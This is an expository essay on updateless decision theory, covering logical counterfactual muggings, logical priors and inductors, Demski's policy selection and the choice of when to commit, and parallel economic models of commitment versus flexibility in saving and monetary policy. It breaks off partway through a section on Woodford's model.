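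An agent with an ignorant prior could still be good at arithmetic. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet of $100 on the digit's parity. The policy "calculate the digit, then bet on the answer" wins $100 whichever parity is right, so it beats guessing under a prior that gives each parity a probability of 0.5. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which describes work by Slepnev and Christiano at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the agent should calculate the digit for an ordinary bet but pay in the mugging.

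### What Omega would have to predict

With a coin, Omega can find out what the agent would do on tails by running the agent's program with "tails" as the input. With a digit that is in fact odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Running the program unchanged doesn't help, because the program will calculate the digit and get an odd number. Nesov's answer is that Omega finds the step in the program that calculates the parity, replaces the result with "even", and sees whether the altered program pays.

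One of Nesov's commenters asked how Omega could do this if the question were whether 1 is even. The commenter concluded that no objective fact settles what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi (which is 5) were even, so the answer depends on the details of Omega's program. Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree, since an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one place in its program, so the change is easy to locate, while the oddness of 1 affects almost everything.

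*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that the change isn't easy to locate even for a distant digit. A capable agent might calculate the digit by several methods, including ones with built-in error checks, random sampling or encrypted numbers. To deceive such an agent consistently, Omega would have to alter all of these calculations and everything connected with them, until it had altered all of mathematics.

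If Omega alters only the obvious calculations, it may treat similar agents differently. Suppose the digit is really odd. One agent has a hidden calculation that Omega misses, so it still believes the digit is odd when Omega's simulation shows it an even one. It infers that it is in a simulation, where paying costs nothing real, and pays. Omega can find all of another agent's calculations, so that agent believes the false digit and refuses. In the real world, only the first agent gets the prize, because of how it calculates. V(π) cannot represent this difference, since it assigns the same payoff in a given world to any two agents with the same policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls the problem unfair for this reason, and treats the real issue as control over the predictor's computation rather than concern for impossible worlds.

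That is a good objection to the mugging as Nesov describes it. It is weaker against Slepnev's argument, where the AI can't calculate the digit, which for all it knows could be even or odd.

### Probabilities for impossible worlds

A maker who wants a logical prior anyway can't have one under the ordinary rules of probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show why in *Logical Induction*, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. When one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that, by the same rule, someone with ten seconds to find the prime factors of 82,717 ought to be certain that they are 181 and 457.

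Only one parity of a digit is logically possible, so a prior that gives each parity 0.5 puts half its weight on logically impossible worlds. A physical world where the coin landed heads is easy to describe, because everything unconnected with the coin can stay as it is. But a contradiction implies every statement. If one adds the false statement "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" to ordinary arithmetic, one can prove that the agent gets $10,000, that it gets nothing, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail in such a world and how the failure affects other statements, and they aren't sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

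Slepnev and Christiano made three attempts to construct a logical prior. The first built theories by adding one axiom at a time, rejecting an axiom only if it led to a contradiction with a short proof. This process can get stuck, because a statement and its negation may both lead to short contradictions with the axioms already added. The second graded each theory by how many consistency tests it passed, but gave the wrong results for statements of the form "if this were true, that would be true".

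The third attempt succeeded, at least on the intended cases. The agent starts with two theories, arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is odd", one of which is inconsistent, and gives each a weight. It samples proofs at random from both, favouring short ones, and keeps the valid proofs that show how much utility it would get from running a particular program. It treats the share of these proofs that give a particular utility as the probability of that utility. The inconsistent theory also proves absurd results, but a proof that uses the contradiction must first establish whether the digit is even or odd, so it will be long and count for little. The agent then runs the program with the highest expected utility. It chooses a program instead of an answer so that it can still decide to calculate the digit for an ordinary bet.

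This works "given a suitable prior", in the notes' words, but somebody still has to list the theories and choose their weights. The agent is ignorant only of the facts that its maker thought to leave open. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016) proposed a different logical prior, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed "logical updatelessness" among the major open problems of decision theory.

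### Thinking produces observations too

Even if the maker could write down a logical prior, the agent would have to calculate with it. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who has tried to build an updateless algorithm for agents with limited computing power, explains why this is difficult by distinguishing plannable observations from unplanned ones. The agent can settle its response to a plannable observation in advance, such as "if the coin lands tails, pay". An unplanned observation also affects what the agent does, but the policy has no entry for it.

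The agent usually hasn't planned how to respond to the results of its own calculations. To choose between policies, it estimates how likely events are, how much each act would be worth, and how its choice in one branch would affect another. If these estimates had come out differently, it would have chosen a different policy, so it has in effect observed them and reacted to them without deciding beforehand how to react.

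The agent could try to plan for these results as well. Each yes-or-no result doubles the number of situations its policy has to cover, so 20 results multiply it by about a million. To choose a sensible policy, the agent also needs to estimate what would happen if it had reached one conclusion in one situation and a different conclusion in another. Those estimates require further calculations, and the agent hasn't planned for their results either. Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan its reaction to everything, because a good plan depends on data that the agent didn't plan for.

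So no agent can be updateless about all of its own thinking. Diffractor proposes a weaker requirement, that in any plannable situation the agent should do at least as well as if it had committed in advance to an act that depends only on plannable information. An agent that meets this requirement can use its calculations freely and never has reason to wish it had ignored them.

### What a logical inductor provides

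The best-developed theory of reasonable beliefs about unproved mathematics is logical induction, by Garrabrant and colleagues. It treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 0.5. Simple computer programs trade these shares while a slow process proves theorems. A changing set of prices is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

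If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. It often recognises a mathematical pattern long before anyone could check the cases one by one, and its beliefs become consistent in the limit. These properties give some justification for the 0.5 in Slepnev's argument. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently, that its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit, and that it doesn't make decisions.

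Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes what is missing. An agent knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, provided that the predictor expects it to take only $5 when the bit is 0. Always taking $10 earns $10. Taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 earns an average of

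0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50

An agent that relies on a logical inductor ends up taking the $10 almost every time. When the bit is 0, it has nothing to gain from the prediction, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. For example, people who don't know a secret may still refuse to answer questions about it, so that refusing doesn't reveal anything when they do know one.

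A Bayesian agent could solve this problem by going back to its prior for the bit and choosing a policy from there. Its original distribution already contains its later probabilities, since those are the original ones conditioned on the evidence. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its later prices come from more trading and calculation and aren't contained in its early prices.

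Researchers tried to avoid this by using universal inductors, which start without any theorems and can be conditioned on them like an ordinary prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this makes the agent updateless about which logical theory is true, but not about the results of computations. The traders inside the inductor can still calculate digits of pi, whichever theory the inductor is unsure of. One could also fix the policy after a short run, as *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes, but someone would then have to decide how long the run should be.

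### Where to draw the line

An agent might be updateless about everything it can plan for, including mathematics, or be updateless about observations but update on its own computations. The table compares these two agents with an ordinary updating agent at the usual stakes, after the coin has landed tails or the agent has worked out that the digit is even.

| | Coin landed tails | Agent calculated an even digit | Ordinary bet on the digit |
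|---|---|---|---|
| Updating agent | refuses | refuses | calculates and wins |
| Updateless about observations only | pays | refuses | calculates and wins |
| Updateless about observations and mathematics | pays | pays | calculates and wins |

The case for treating mathematical facts like other facts is that it can be hard to tell which kind you are ignorant of. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer. Another commenter thought the difference was important because an updateless agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but learns from a calculation which worlds are in the collection. On this view, the agent has discovered that the odd-digit world was never in the collection, so it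 has no reason to care about that world and shouldn't pay.

A commenter on Soto's 2024 post also favoured updating on computations and staying updateless about observations. Such an agent would still cooperate in the cases likely to come up in practice, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in muggings that use mathematical facts, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of those, and suggested that the agent could sometimes protect itself by making a commitment or building another agent. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, holds a similar view. Kosoy thinks that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and would have an agent keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. Kosoy has a formal criterion for this idea and believes, but hasn't yet shown, that it guarantees the kind of learning Demski wants.

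The claim about thinking clearly is too strong. Suppose an agent of this kind expects Omega to ask about a digit that it could calculate first. If it calculates the digit, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even, so Omega would pay it nothing when the digit is odd. If it doesn't calculate the digit, it will pay, and the game is worth $4,950. It would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid the calculation. An agent that was updateless about mathematics could calculate the digit without losing anything.

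The first of Soto's two replies to the commenter was that no sharp line separates computational information from empirical information. Soto traced this point to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web, but wasn't sure it would matter in practice. The commenter didn't see any vagueness, because given a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, one can define an agent that is updateless about that prior and updates on whatever it calculates internally. Someone else added that empirical uncertainty would remain even with unlimited computing power, because several consistent worlds fit what the agent knows, while enough computing power would find the one answer to a mathematical question.

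These answers draw a definite line between internal calculation and observation, but it oddly leads agents with the same knowledge of pi to act differently. Suppose one agent works out that the digit is even, while another reads this off a pocket calculator. The first refuses to pay Omega because it learned the digit by internal calculation. The second pays because it has made an observation, so it still judges its policy by a prior that leaves the digit open. One could count the calculator's display as a computation, but then the agent has to decide which parts of the world count as doing its calculations.

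Soto's second reply was that even if everyone agreed on the line, other agents might not respect it. An agent that stays updateless about logic may gain an advantage over one that updates. Soto would be happy to update on computations if all the others did, but thought advanced AI systems were not very likely to settle on this, since they might start from different priors and make commitments early. Soto also doubted that an agent could protect itself with a commitment, because it would have to choose the commitment before thinking much about anything. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some value, but asked why it would matter if a few others were updateless about logic, and asked for a bargaining example in which this was useful. The commenter thought Soto's own examples suggested that being updateless about logic leads to terrible decisions. They left the rest for a conversation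 in person.

The author of *Doubts about Updatelessness* would draw the line according to what the predictor does. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it three times out of four. Omega asks for $1 if the second bit is 0, and if it is 1, pays $2 to an agent that would have paid. Paying whatever the first bit says is worth $0.50 on average. Looking at the first bit and paying only if it is 1 is worth

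0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

so the agent should look. This assumes that when Omega imagines the second bit coming out differently, it leaves the first one as it was. If Omega would change both, the agent should choose its policy without looking. The same rule can apply to mathematics, so that the agent learns every fact that Omega would hold fixed and is updateless about the rest. To follow it, the agent has to know which facts those are. For a distant digit of pi, that depends on how Omega imagines a world where the digit is different, and Nesov and the commenters never agreed on how it should.

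## How long should an agent think before choosing its policy?

An agent that doesn't know which facts Omega would hold fixed could instead think for a limited time, choose a policy based on what it has worked out by then, and keep to that policy whatever it learns later. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this idea into a definite procedure. The main open question is how long the agent should think before choosing.

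### Policy selection step by step

The procedure uses a logical inductor, an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a reasoner to a person filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for every statement and a new column of probabilities each day. Let Bₙ stand for column n. An agent facing problem number n does the following:

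1. It runs the inductor for m = f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski gives log(n) as an example.
2. It uses the early column, Bₘ, to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that reads the later column and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor on to step n.
4. It gives Bₙ to the policy and performs the act that comes out.

If somebody offers a bet on a digit of pi, for example, a good policy is to bet on whichever parity has the higher probability in Bₙ. The agent can see that this policy is good long before it knows the digit.

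The formula for the second step is

best policy = argmax Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

where "argmax" picks the policy p, out of a list of candidates, that makes the expression largest. Eₘ is an expected value calculated from the early column, and U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x. The formula refers to x instead of n because n may be such a large number that the early column doesn't yet contain any statements about it. The agent therefore considers problems in general for which it would choose a policy at step m. This shouldn't do much harm, because the policy can look up facts about the real n in the later column.

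The list of candidates grows with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it has to grow slowly because early estimates contain errors. An agent that picks the highest of many such estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

The agent also occasionally chooses a policy at random, at moments that the early column can't predict. Without these random choices, an agent that wrongly believed that taking $10 would be a disaster might always take $5 and never discover its mistake.

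An agent could also gain some of the benefits of early commitment by thinking less and then acting immediately. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the same idea, points out that this makes the agent more predictable but also less intelligent. Policy selection lets the agent use its later beliefs, but only in the way it chose based on its early beliefs. Demski describes the result as mostly updateless, with f determining how updateless it is.

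### Muggings and weak predictors

Suppose Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on the parity of a digit of pi that the agent can't work out in f(n) steps. The early column gives each parity a probability of about 0.5, so the agent expects a policy of paying to be worth $4,950 and chooses it. By step n the agent may know that the digit is even, but it pays anyway. If the agent can work out the digit within f(n) steps, it refuses.

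The procedure also works when the predictor is weaker than the agent. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can run the inductor for only g(n) steps, fewer than n. It puts $1 million in the closed box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will leave the other $1,000 behind. The agent can think for longer, so by step n it can work out exactly what the predictor did. If it decided then, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would learn to expect this and leave the closed box empty.

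An agent that uses policy selection can get the million if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). The predictor can then follow the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know what is in the box when it chooses, so it can take into account how its choice affects the prediction. Its best policy is to take one box with a probability just above the cutoff. At 96 per cent, for example, it would earn $1,000,040 on average. If the predictor instead put in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent would always take one box.

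The agent must choose early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to know that the predictor is reliable. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that there is very unlikely to be such a time for an agent that relies only on proofs. There quite likely is one for a logical inductor, because it can learn to trust a predictor that uses stronger methods of proof. In the flower-planting case, the agent must choose even earlier, before it has inferred that it exists.

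Policy selection seems to fail in Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. Demski sketched a proof, which Christiano doubted, that for any f that keeps growing, the agent eventually refuses to cross except in those experiments.

### Four digits and two stopping points

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of f. Suppose n is a million, and Omega offers an agent four muggings at the usual stakes, each based on a different digit of pi. All four digits are even, but some take longer to compute than others. An agent that uses f(n) = √n chooses its policies after 1,000 steps, while one that uses f(n) = log₂ n chooses after about 20.

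Suppose also that, after m steps, the inductor's probabilities for other questions may be off by as much as 1/√m. Real logical inductors don't guarantee this bound at any particular step, but the assumption gives a rough idea of how crude early beliefs might be.

| | Steps needed to work out the digit | Policy chosen after 20 steps | Policy chosen after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit A | 10 | refuses | refuses |
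| Digit B | 300 | pays | refuses |
| Digit C | 20,000 | pays | pays |
| Digit D | 800,000 | pays | pays |
| Possible error in other probabilities | | 22 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

An updating agent that thought for all million steps before deciding would refuse all four muggings. The agent that chooses after 20 steps seems to do best, since it accepts three. But the table assumes that nothing else in that agent's early beliefs counts against paying.

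The agent might instead meet No-mega, the being who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If a well-informed prior that leaves the digit uncertain gave No-mega a probability of 0.2, paying would be worth 0.8 × $4,950 = $3,960 and refusing would be worth 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000, so the agent should pay. It should refuse only if No-mega's probability is above about 0.33.

After 1,000 steps, the agent's estimate is between 0.17 and 0.23, and it still pays for C and D. After 20 steps, the estimate could be as high as 0.42, in which case the agent refuses every mugging and, by the well-informed prior, loses $1,960 on each of B, C and D. By step n the agent may know that its early estimate was too high. That helps only if its policy includes an instruction to reconsider, and the agent had only 20 steps of thought in which to decide whether to include one.

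Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that accepts muggings on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. An agent with a slower-growing f also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. In the example, the agent that uses log₂ n wouldn't get 1,000 steps of early thought until n had 302 digits.

Because f(n) keeps growing, though, an agent that treats each request as a new problem need not pay forever in Demski's weekly mugging. If Omega used digit C every week, the agent with f(n) = √n would stop paying when n reached 400 million, because it could then work out the digit before choosing its policy. The agent with f(n) = log₂ n would keep paying until n had 6,021 digits.

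### Why there is no rule for choosing f

Someone who knew all the numbers in the example could do better than either agent by stopping anywhere from 59 to 299 steps. That is late enough to get a safe estimate for No-mega and early enough to accept B, C and D. No single stopping point would work for digit A, because the agent works out that digit before its other beliefs are good enough.

A real agent doesn't know these numbers at the start. To find the right range, it would need to know how hard each digit is to compute, how quickly its other beliefs will improve, and which facts Omega will ask about. Finding this out takes thought, and by the time the agent finishes, it may have worked out some of the digits too.

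Demski's results don't settle the choice either, because they describe what happens as n grows without limit. For instance, if the digit in problem n always takes about n/2 steps to work out, √n and log₂ n both eventually lead the agent to pay. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" that depends on a careful choice of f. The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it needs to be updateless about. Demski would be surprised to find a principled way to identify this moment, but also surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it.

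Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide how to respond to each as soon as it found it. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough for it to recognise a mugging or respond sensibly. Demski also doubted that facts divide neatly into those an agent should ignore and those it should use. For example, the agent in Newcomb's problem with a 95 per cent cutoff does best with a policy that mixes two acts.

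### Adding more stages

Ngo asked whether the agent could repeat this method. It would run the inductor for f(f(n)) steps and use the resulting beliefs to decide how to choose a policy using its beliefs at step f(n). If f(n) is √n and n is a million, the agent would make the first decision after about 32 steps and the second after 1,000.

This can be an improvement. After 32 steps, the agent in the example knows digit A but not digit B, so it could instruct its second stage to use the better estimate for No-mega but ignore anything it has learned about B. The agent would then accept B, C and D, and would be much less likely to make a mistake about No-mega.

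However, the first stage must decide which later conclusions to use and which to ignore. Its probabilities may be off by 18 percentage points, and it could easily choose wrongly, for example by making the second stage ignore its estimate for No-mega as well. Another stage to supervise the first would have only about six steps of thought, and a stage before that would have two.

*Predictable Exploration* had already considered a long series of stages and run into the same difficulty. Some stage must come first, and somebody has to choose the earliest one they are willing to trust. The agent should decide at the first stage where it can do so sensibly, but nobody has defined "sensibly".

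Soto, replying to Ngo under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, made much the same point after trying extra stages. Extra stages give the agent more protection from information it would be better off not using, but they also lead the very early stage to make more silly decisions. How fast f should grow remains open.

Soto went further and argued that no general solution is possible. Calling an agent's early beliefs chaotic just means that it has updated on too little, and saying that it knows something it should have been updateless about means that it has updated on too much. To get the amount right, the agent must already know what to update on. It could have learned this by thinking for a long time, in which case it has already updated on everything, or it could have started with a lucky prior.

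This argument is convincing against a rule meant to work for every prior and every problem. It doesn't rule out an f that works well enough in our world, as 100 steps does for three of the four digits, and Soto accepts that people might find one by looking at real cases. Demski similarly told Ngo that, ideally, people's own intuitions would guide the choice of what an agent should be updateless about.

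### What to update on as a free parameter

Soto's view came out of a research project with Demski and Alex Appel. The three wrote a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which *Martín Soto CV* lists under a 2023 symposium. They used logical inductors to build mathematical learning into the decision procedure, and had some ideas for combining the benefits of learning with those of updatelessness.

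In Soto's later account, the project only made the trade-off look more fundamental. Exactly what the agent should update on turned out to be a "free parameter", which the theory doesn't determine and someone has to supply. In policy selection, f is a simple version of this parameter. It makes the agent update on everything it can learn by a certain step. But the parameter could be more complicated than a stopping point. An agent might use its later estimate for No-mega but not its later knowledge of digit B, even if it acquired both at the same step.

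Soto thinks an agent might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe to use, and such rules of thumb could work very well in practice. But the agent has to judge these rules by its prior, and agents with different priors may disagree about which areas are safe. Soto says Daniel Herrmann advocates updating on everything, which avoids having to choose which discoveries to use but gives up the benefits of updatelessness.

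Soto also reported some more encouraging unpublished results of Diffractor's, which suggested that good updateless policies aren't so hard to compute and do well in the long run. These results rest on the assumption that there isn't too much information that an agent would be worse off for learning. If an agent rarely encounters such information, it can learn a lot before it commits without losing much.

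### A different standpoint for each question

In April 2024, Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, began to set out an approach that doesn't rely on a single stopping point. One part of it starts from the ordinary reason to think for longer. Let Fₐ be the value that the agent's later self will assign to act a. The agent doesn't know these values yet, but it knows that

E[max Fₐ] ≥ max E[Fₐ]

because the best act by the later estimates is at least as good, by those estimates, as any act it could name now. Suppose one act is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $10, and another is certain to be worth $4. An agent that chooses now takes the first act and expects $5. If it waits to find out, it takes the first act when that is worth $10 and the second act otherwise, so it expects $7.

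Given certain assumptions, logical inductors come to favour waiting for this reason. Diffractor considers one of these assumptions especially dubious, namely that deciding on an act now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that act if it waits. This is false if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but isn't clever enough to foresee what the agent's later self will do. It is also false if the later self will predictably misjudge the consequences. The assumption also fails in a mugging based on a digit, because the agent wants to pay before it calculates that the digit is even but not afterwards.

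For effects on other branches, *UDT1.01* therefore has the agent defer to its latest past self that didn't yet know the outcome and could still have committed the agent to an act. A more recent self would already know the outcome and see no reason to pay, while an earlier one would prefer to leave the commitment to a better-informed successor.

In the example, this agent would judge the mugging on digit B by its beliefs after 299 steps, and the mugging on D by its beliefs after 799,999. It would accept B, C and D, with an error of at most six percentage points in its estimates for No-mega. Digit A would still be difficult, because the error after nine steps could be 33 points, and the past self must also have had some opinion about what a commitment would achieve. If the agent needed 50 steps to form any opinion about Omega, no past self would qualify to judge A.

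This approach is more flexible than a single f, and it treats old commitments as strong reasons instead of absolute rules. The agent can break a commitment if the direct effects of its act now look far more important than its past self expected. But it still needs a way to decide when it came to know each fact. A logical inductor's probability for a digit may rise gradually from 0.5 to nearly one, so someone has to set the confidence at which the agent counts as knowing the digit. Diffractor was still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self, and had not yet made the algorithm work with a logical inductor.

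## What does economics say about commitment and flexibility?

Economists have long studied a problem much like an updateless agent's. People saving for old age and central banks promising low inflation can gain by binding themselves in advance, because a rule protects them from later temptation. But the rule also stops them from acting on what they learn later, unless it provides for that information. As Halac and Yared point out in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, a fiscal constitution can't spell out a policy for every contingency, so it may be best to leave the government some discretion.

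The economic models assume that a rule, unlike an ideal updateless agent's policy, can't respond to everything. Economists use them to work out how much freedom the rule should leave.

### A saver who will be tempted

The best-known model of this kind comes from Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. A person has a sum of money to divide between spending c now and saving k for later. How much they need the money now depends on a number θ, which they will learn only when the time comes. Beforehand, they want to maximise the average value of

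θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W give the utility of spending and of savings. When the time comes, they know θ but give the future a smaller weight β, between zero and one, so they maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

The earlier and later selves agree on how likely each value of θ is and on what each value means for spending, but they disagree about how much weight to give the future, and only about that.

The earlier self can remove some of the later self's options, for example by locking money away. It can't make these restrictions depend on θ, because only the later self can observe θ. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could set the right amount to spend for each value of θ, and the temptation would do no harm.

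Suppose the person has $1,000 and each utility is the logarithm of the amount, so that every doubling is worth the same. In an ordinary month θ is 0.8, in a hard month it is 1.2, and the two are equally likely. The earlier self would like to spend $444 in an ordinary month and $545 in a hard one. Amador and colleagues show that the best rule for a case with two values of θ depends on how β compares with two thresholds. The lower one is the ratio of the two values, here 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The upper one is

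β* = θₗ × [U(cₕ) − U(cₗ)] / [W(y − cₗ) − W(y − cₕ)]

where y is the total sum, θₗ is the lower value of θ, and cₗ and cₕ are the amounts the earlier self would like to spend. At β*, a person in an ordinary month is indifferent between the two amounts. In the example β* is about 0.82.

| Weight on the future (β) | Best rule: ordinary month | Best rule: hard month | Spending with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
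| 0.9 | $444 | $545 | $471 or $571 |
| 0.75 | $468 | $564 | $516 or $615 |
| 0.6 | $500 | $500 | $571 or $667 |

When β is 0.9, the earlier self can get exactly what it wants by allowing only two amounts, $444 and $545. In an ordinary month, the later self would like to spend a little more than $444, but it chooses $444 because $545 is too much.

When β is 0.75, the later self would take the $545 even in an ordinary month. The rule can still separate the two kinds of month, but only by raising both amounts above what the earlier self wanted, so that the lower one is more attractive and the higher one is too extravagant for an ordinary month. When β is below 0.67, the harm from raising the amounts outweighs the benefit of separating the months. The best rule is then to spend $500 in both kinds of month, so the person gets no benefit from knowing which kind it is.

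### Why the best rule is often a minimum

Needs usually vary by degrees, so Amador and colleagues also let θ take any value in a range. A tempted person with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Someone with a need of 1.0 behaves as if it were 1.25, which is within that range. But someone with a need above 1.2 behaves as if it were more than 1.5, the greatest need anyone has. Letting such people choose among high levels of spending is pointless, because they would always spend too much by the earlier self's standard.

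The best rule therefore always makes everyone above some cutoff spend the same amount, and the cutoff is lower than this argument alone suggests. If the cutoff θₚ falls inside the range of needs, it satisfies

θₚ/β = the average need among people with a need of at least θₚ

In the example, θₚ is 1.0. People with smaller needs choose freely, while those with larger needs all spend $556. The earlier self can achieve this by requiring the later self to save at least $444. This minimum binds in half of all cases. With a β of 0.9, the required saving falls to $423 and binds in 27 per cent of cases. With a β of 0.5 or less, it is $500 and the later self has no useful freedom left.

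A minimum is not always the whole of the best rule. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) its density, which measures how common needs close to θ are. Amador and colleagues prove that a simple minimum is optimal if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

increases with θ all the way up to the cutoff. This rules out densities that fall too steeply. Where the density does fall steeply, the earlier self can gain by removing a range of spending levels from the middle of the menu. People who would have chosen an amount in the gap move to one of its edges. If most of them have needs near the lower edge, more will cut their spending than raise it.

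When there are three levels of need and the middle one is rare, the best rule can let people choose the middle option only if they throw away some money. This waste makes the option less tempting to people who don't need it, and its average cost is low because few people choose the option.

The condition holds for many common distributions, and for nearly all of them when the temptation is weak. When it holds, a saver can implement the best rule by putting the right amount into an account that pays the same interest but doesn't allow early withdrawals. The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. If only the government knows how useful the spending would be, the citizens' best constitution limits spending and, under the same condition, needs no other rule.

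### A central bank with private information

In the savings model, the rule is there because the later self wants something different. A central bank may need a rule even if its aims never change. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe study this case in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). In each period, workers first set their wages according to the inflation they expect, e. The bank then learns something about the economy that nobody else can see, represented by s, and chooses inflation π. (In the rest of this section, π stands for inflation rather than a policy.) Unemployment is N + e − π, where N is its natural rate. In the paper's main example, society's loss is

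½[(N + e − π)² + (π − s)²]

so s is the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment didn't matter.

Once workers have set their wages, the bank can lower unemployment by creating more inflation than they expected. If it is free to choose, it sets π = (N + e + s)/2. Workers foresee this and expect inflation to average N, so average unemployment is no lower and everyone has to put up with the inflation.

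Suppose N is 3 per cent and s is equally likely to be anywhere from −8 to 8. Four arrangements then compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Inflation (per cent) | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see s and the bank commits to the best plan | −4 to 4 | 0 | 9.8 |
| The bank alone sees s and chooses freely up to a cap of 2 | −2 to 2 | 1 | 12.0 |
| The bank alone sees s and chooses freely | −1 to 7 | 3 | 14.3 |
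| The bank always sets inflation at 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.2 |

The best plan sets inflation at half of s, but this is impossible when only the bank sees s, because the bank would exaggerate it. The best rule is then a 2 per cent cap on inflation. Under this cap, the bank uses its knowledge of s when s is negative and is held to the cap when s is positive. As N grows relative to the spread of s, the temptation grows and the best cap tightens. Once N reaches 8, the bank should have no discretion.

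Matthew Canzoneri had earlier conjectured that the best arrangement would be complicated, because the bank's treatment today could depend on all its past reports. Athey and colleagues prove that a cap is enough if the distribution of s satisfies a monotone hazard condition. They also give examples where the condition fails and the best rule does depend on past reports.

The model has cross-branch dependence even though it has no Omega. Workers set wages based on e, the average inflation across all the values s might take, so what the bank would do after seeing a high s affects its results when it sees a low one. A bank that chooses afresh after seeing s treats e as fixed, just as an updating agent treats the result of the coin flip as fixed.

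### Rules that bend or break

Later work covers cases where outsiders can check some of the hidden information, or where nobody can fully enforce the rule. In Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, whoever writes the rule can pay to find out what the better-informed agent knows. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may take any action below the threshold or, if that is too restrictive, ask for a check and then take whatever action the facts justify.

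A government can also ignore its own rule. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2019), Halac and Yared assume that only penalties can deter it, and that their severity is limited. The penalties hurt society as well as the government. Under a condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest possible penalty for any violation. If penalties are weak and the shocks that would lead to a violation are rare, the best limit is one that the government will sometimes break.

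The models above assume that each period's shock is independent of the last, but shocks to government finances usually persist, since a war or a recession can last for years. Halac and Yared find that when shocks persist, the best rule depends on history, and a government allowed to rewrite the rule later would not choose to continue it. The original rule uses the prospect of future treatment to influence current behaviour, and once that behaviour is in the past, the government no longer has this reason to follow through.

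The rule's author may also be unsure how strong the temptation will be. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) find that the best rule is simpler when its author doesn't know the agent's preferences, because a sophisticated rule gives the agent more room for manipulation.

### The first period of a plan

All of these models assume that someone makes the rule before the temptation arises. But a central bank has usually been operating for decades when it decides to adopt a rule. In *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, Woodford (2010) asks whether such a bank should treat the day of its decision as special.

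In the standard New Keynesian model, firms change their prices only occasionally, so the prices they set today depend on the inflation they expect later. This gives

π = κx + δπᵉ + u

where x is the output gap (how far output is above its natural level, in per cent), πᵉ is next period's expected inflation, u is a shock to costs, δ is a discount factor and κ is a positive constant. The bank wants to keep the discounted sum of π² + λx² as small as possible, where λ is the weight it gives to output.

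A promise of low inflation tomorrow lowers πᵉ, which makes it easier to control inflation today. The best plan the bank can choose today therefore includes such promises. In its opening period, the plan follows the rule

π = −(λ/κ)x

and in every later period it follows

π = −(λ/κ)(x − previous x)

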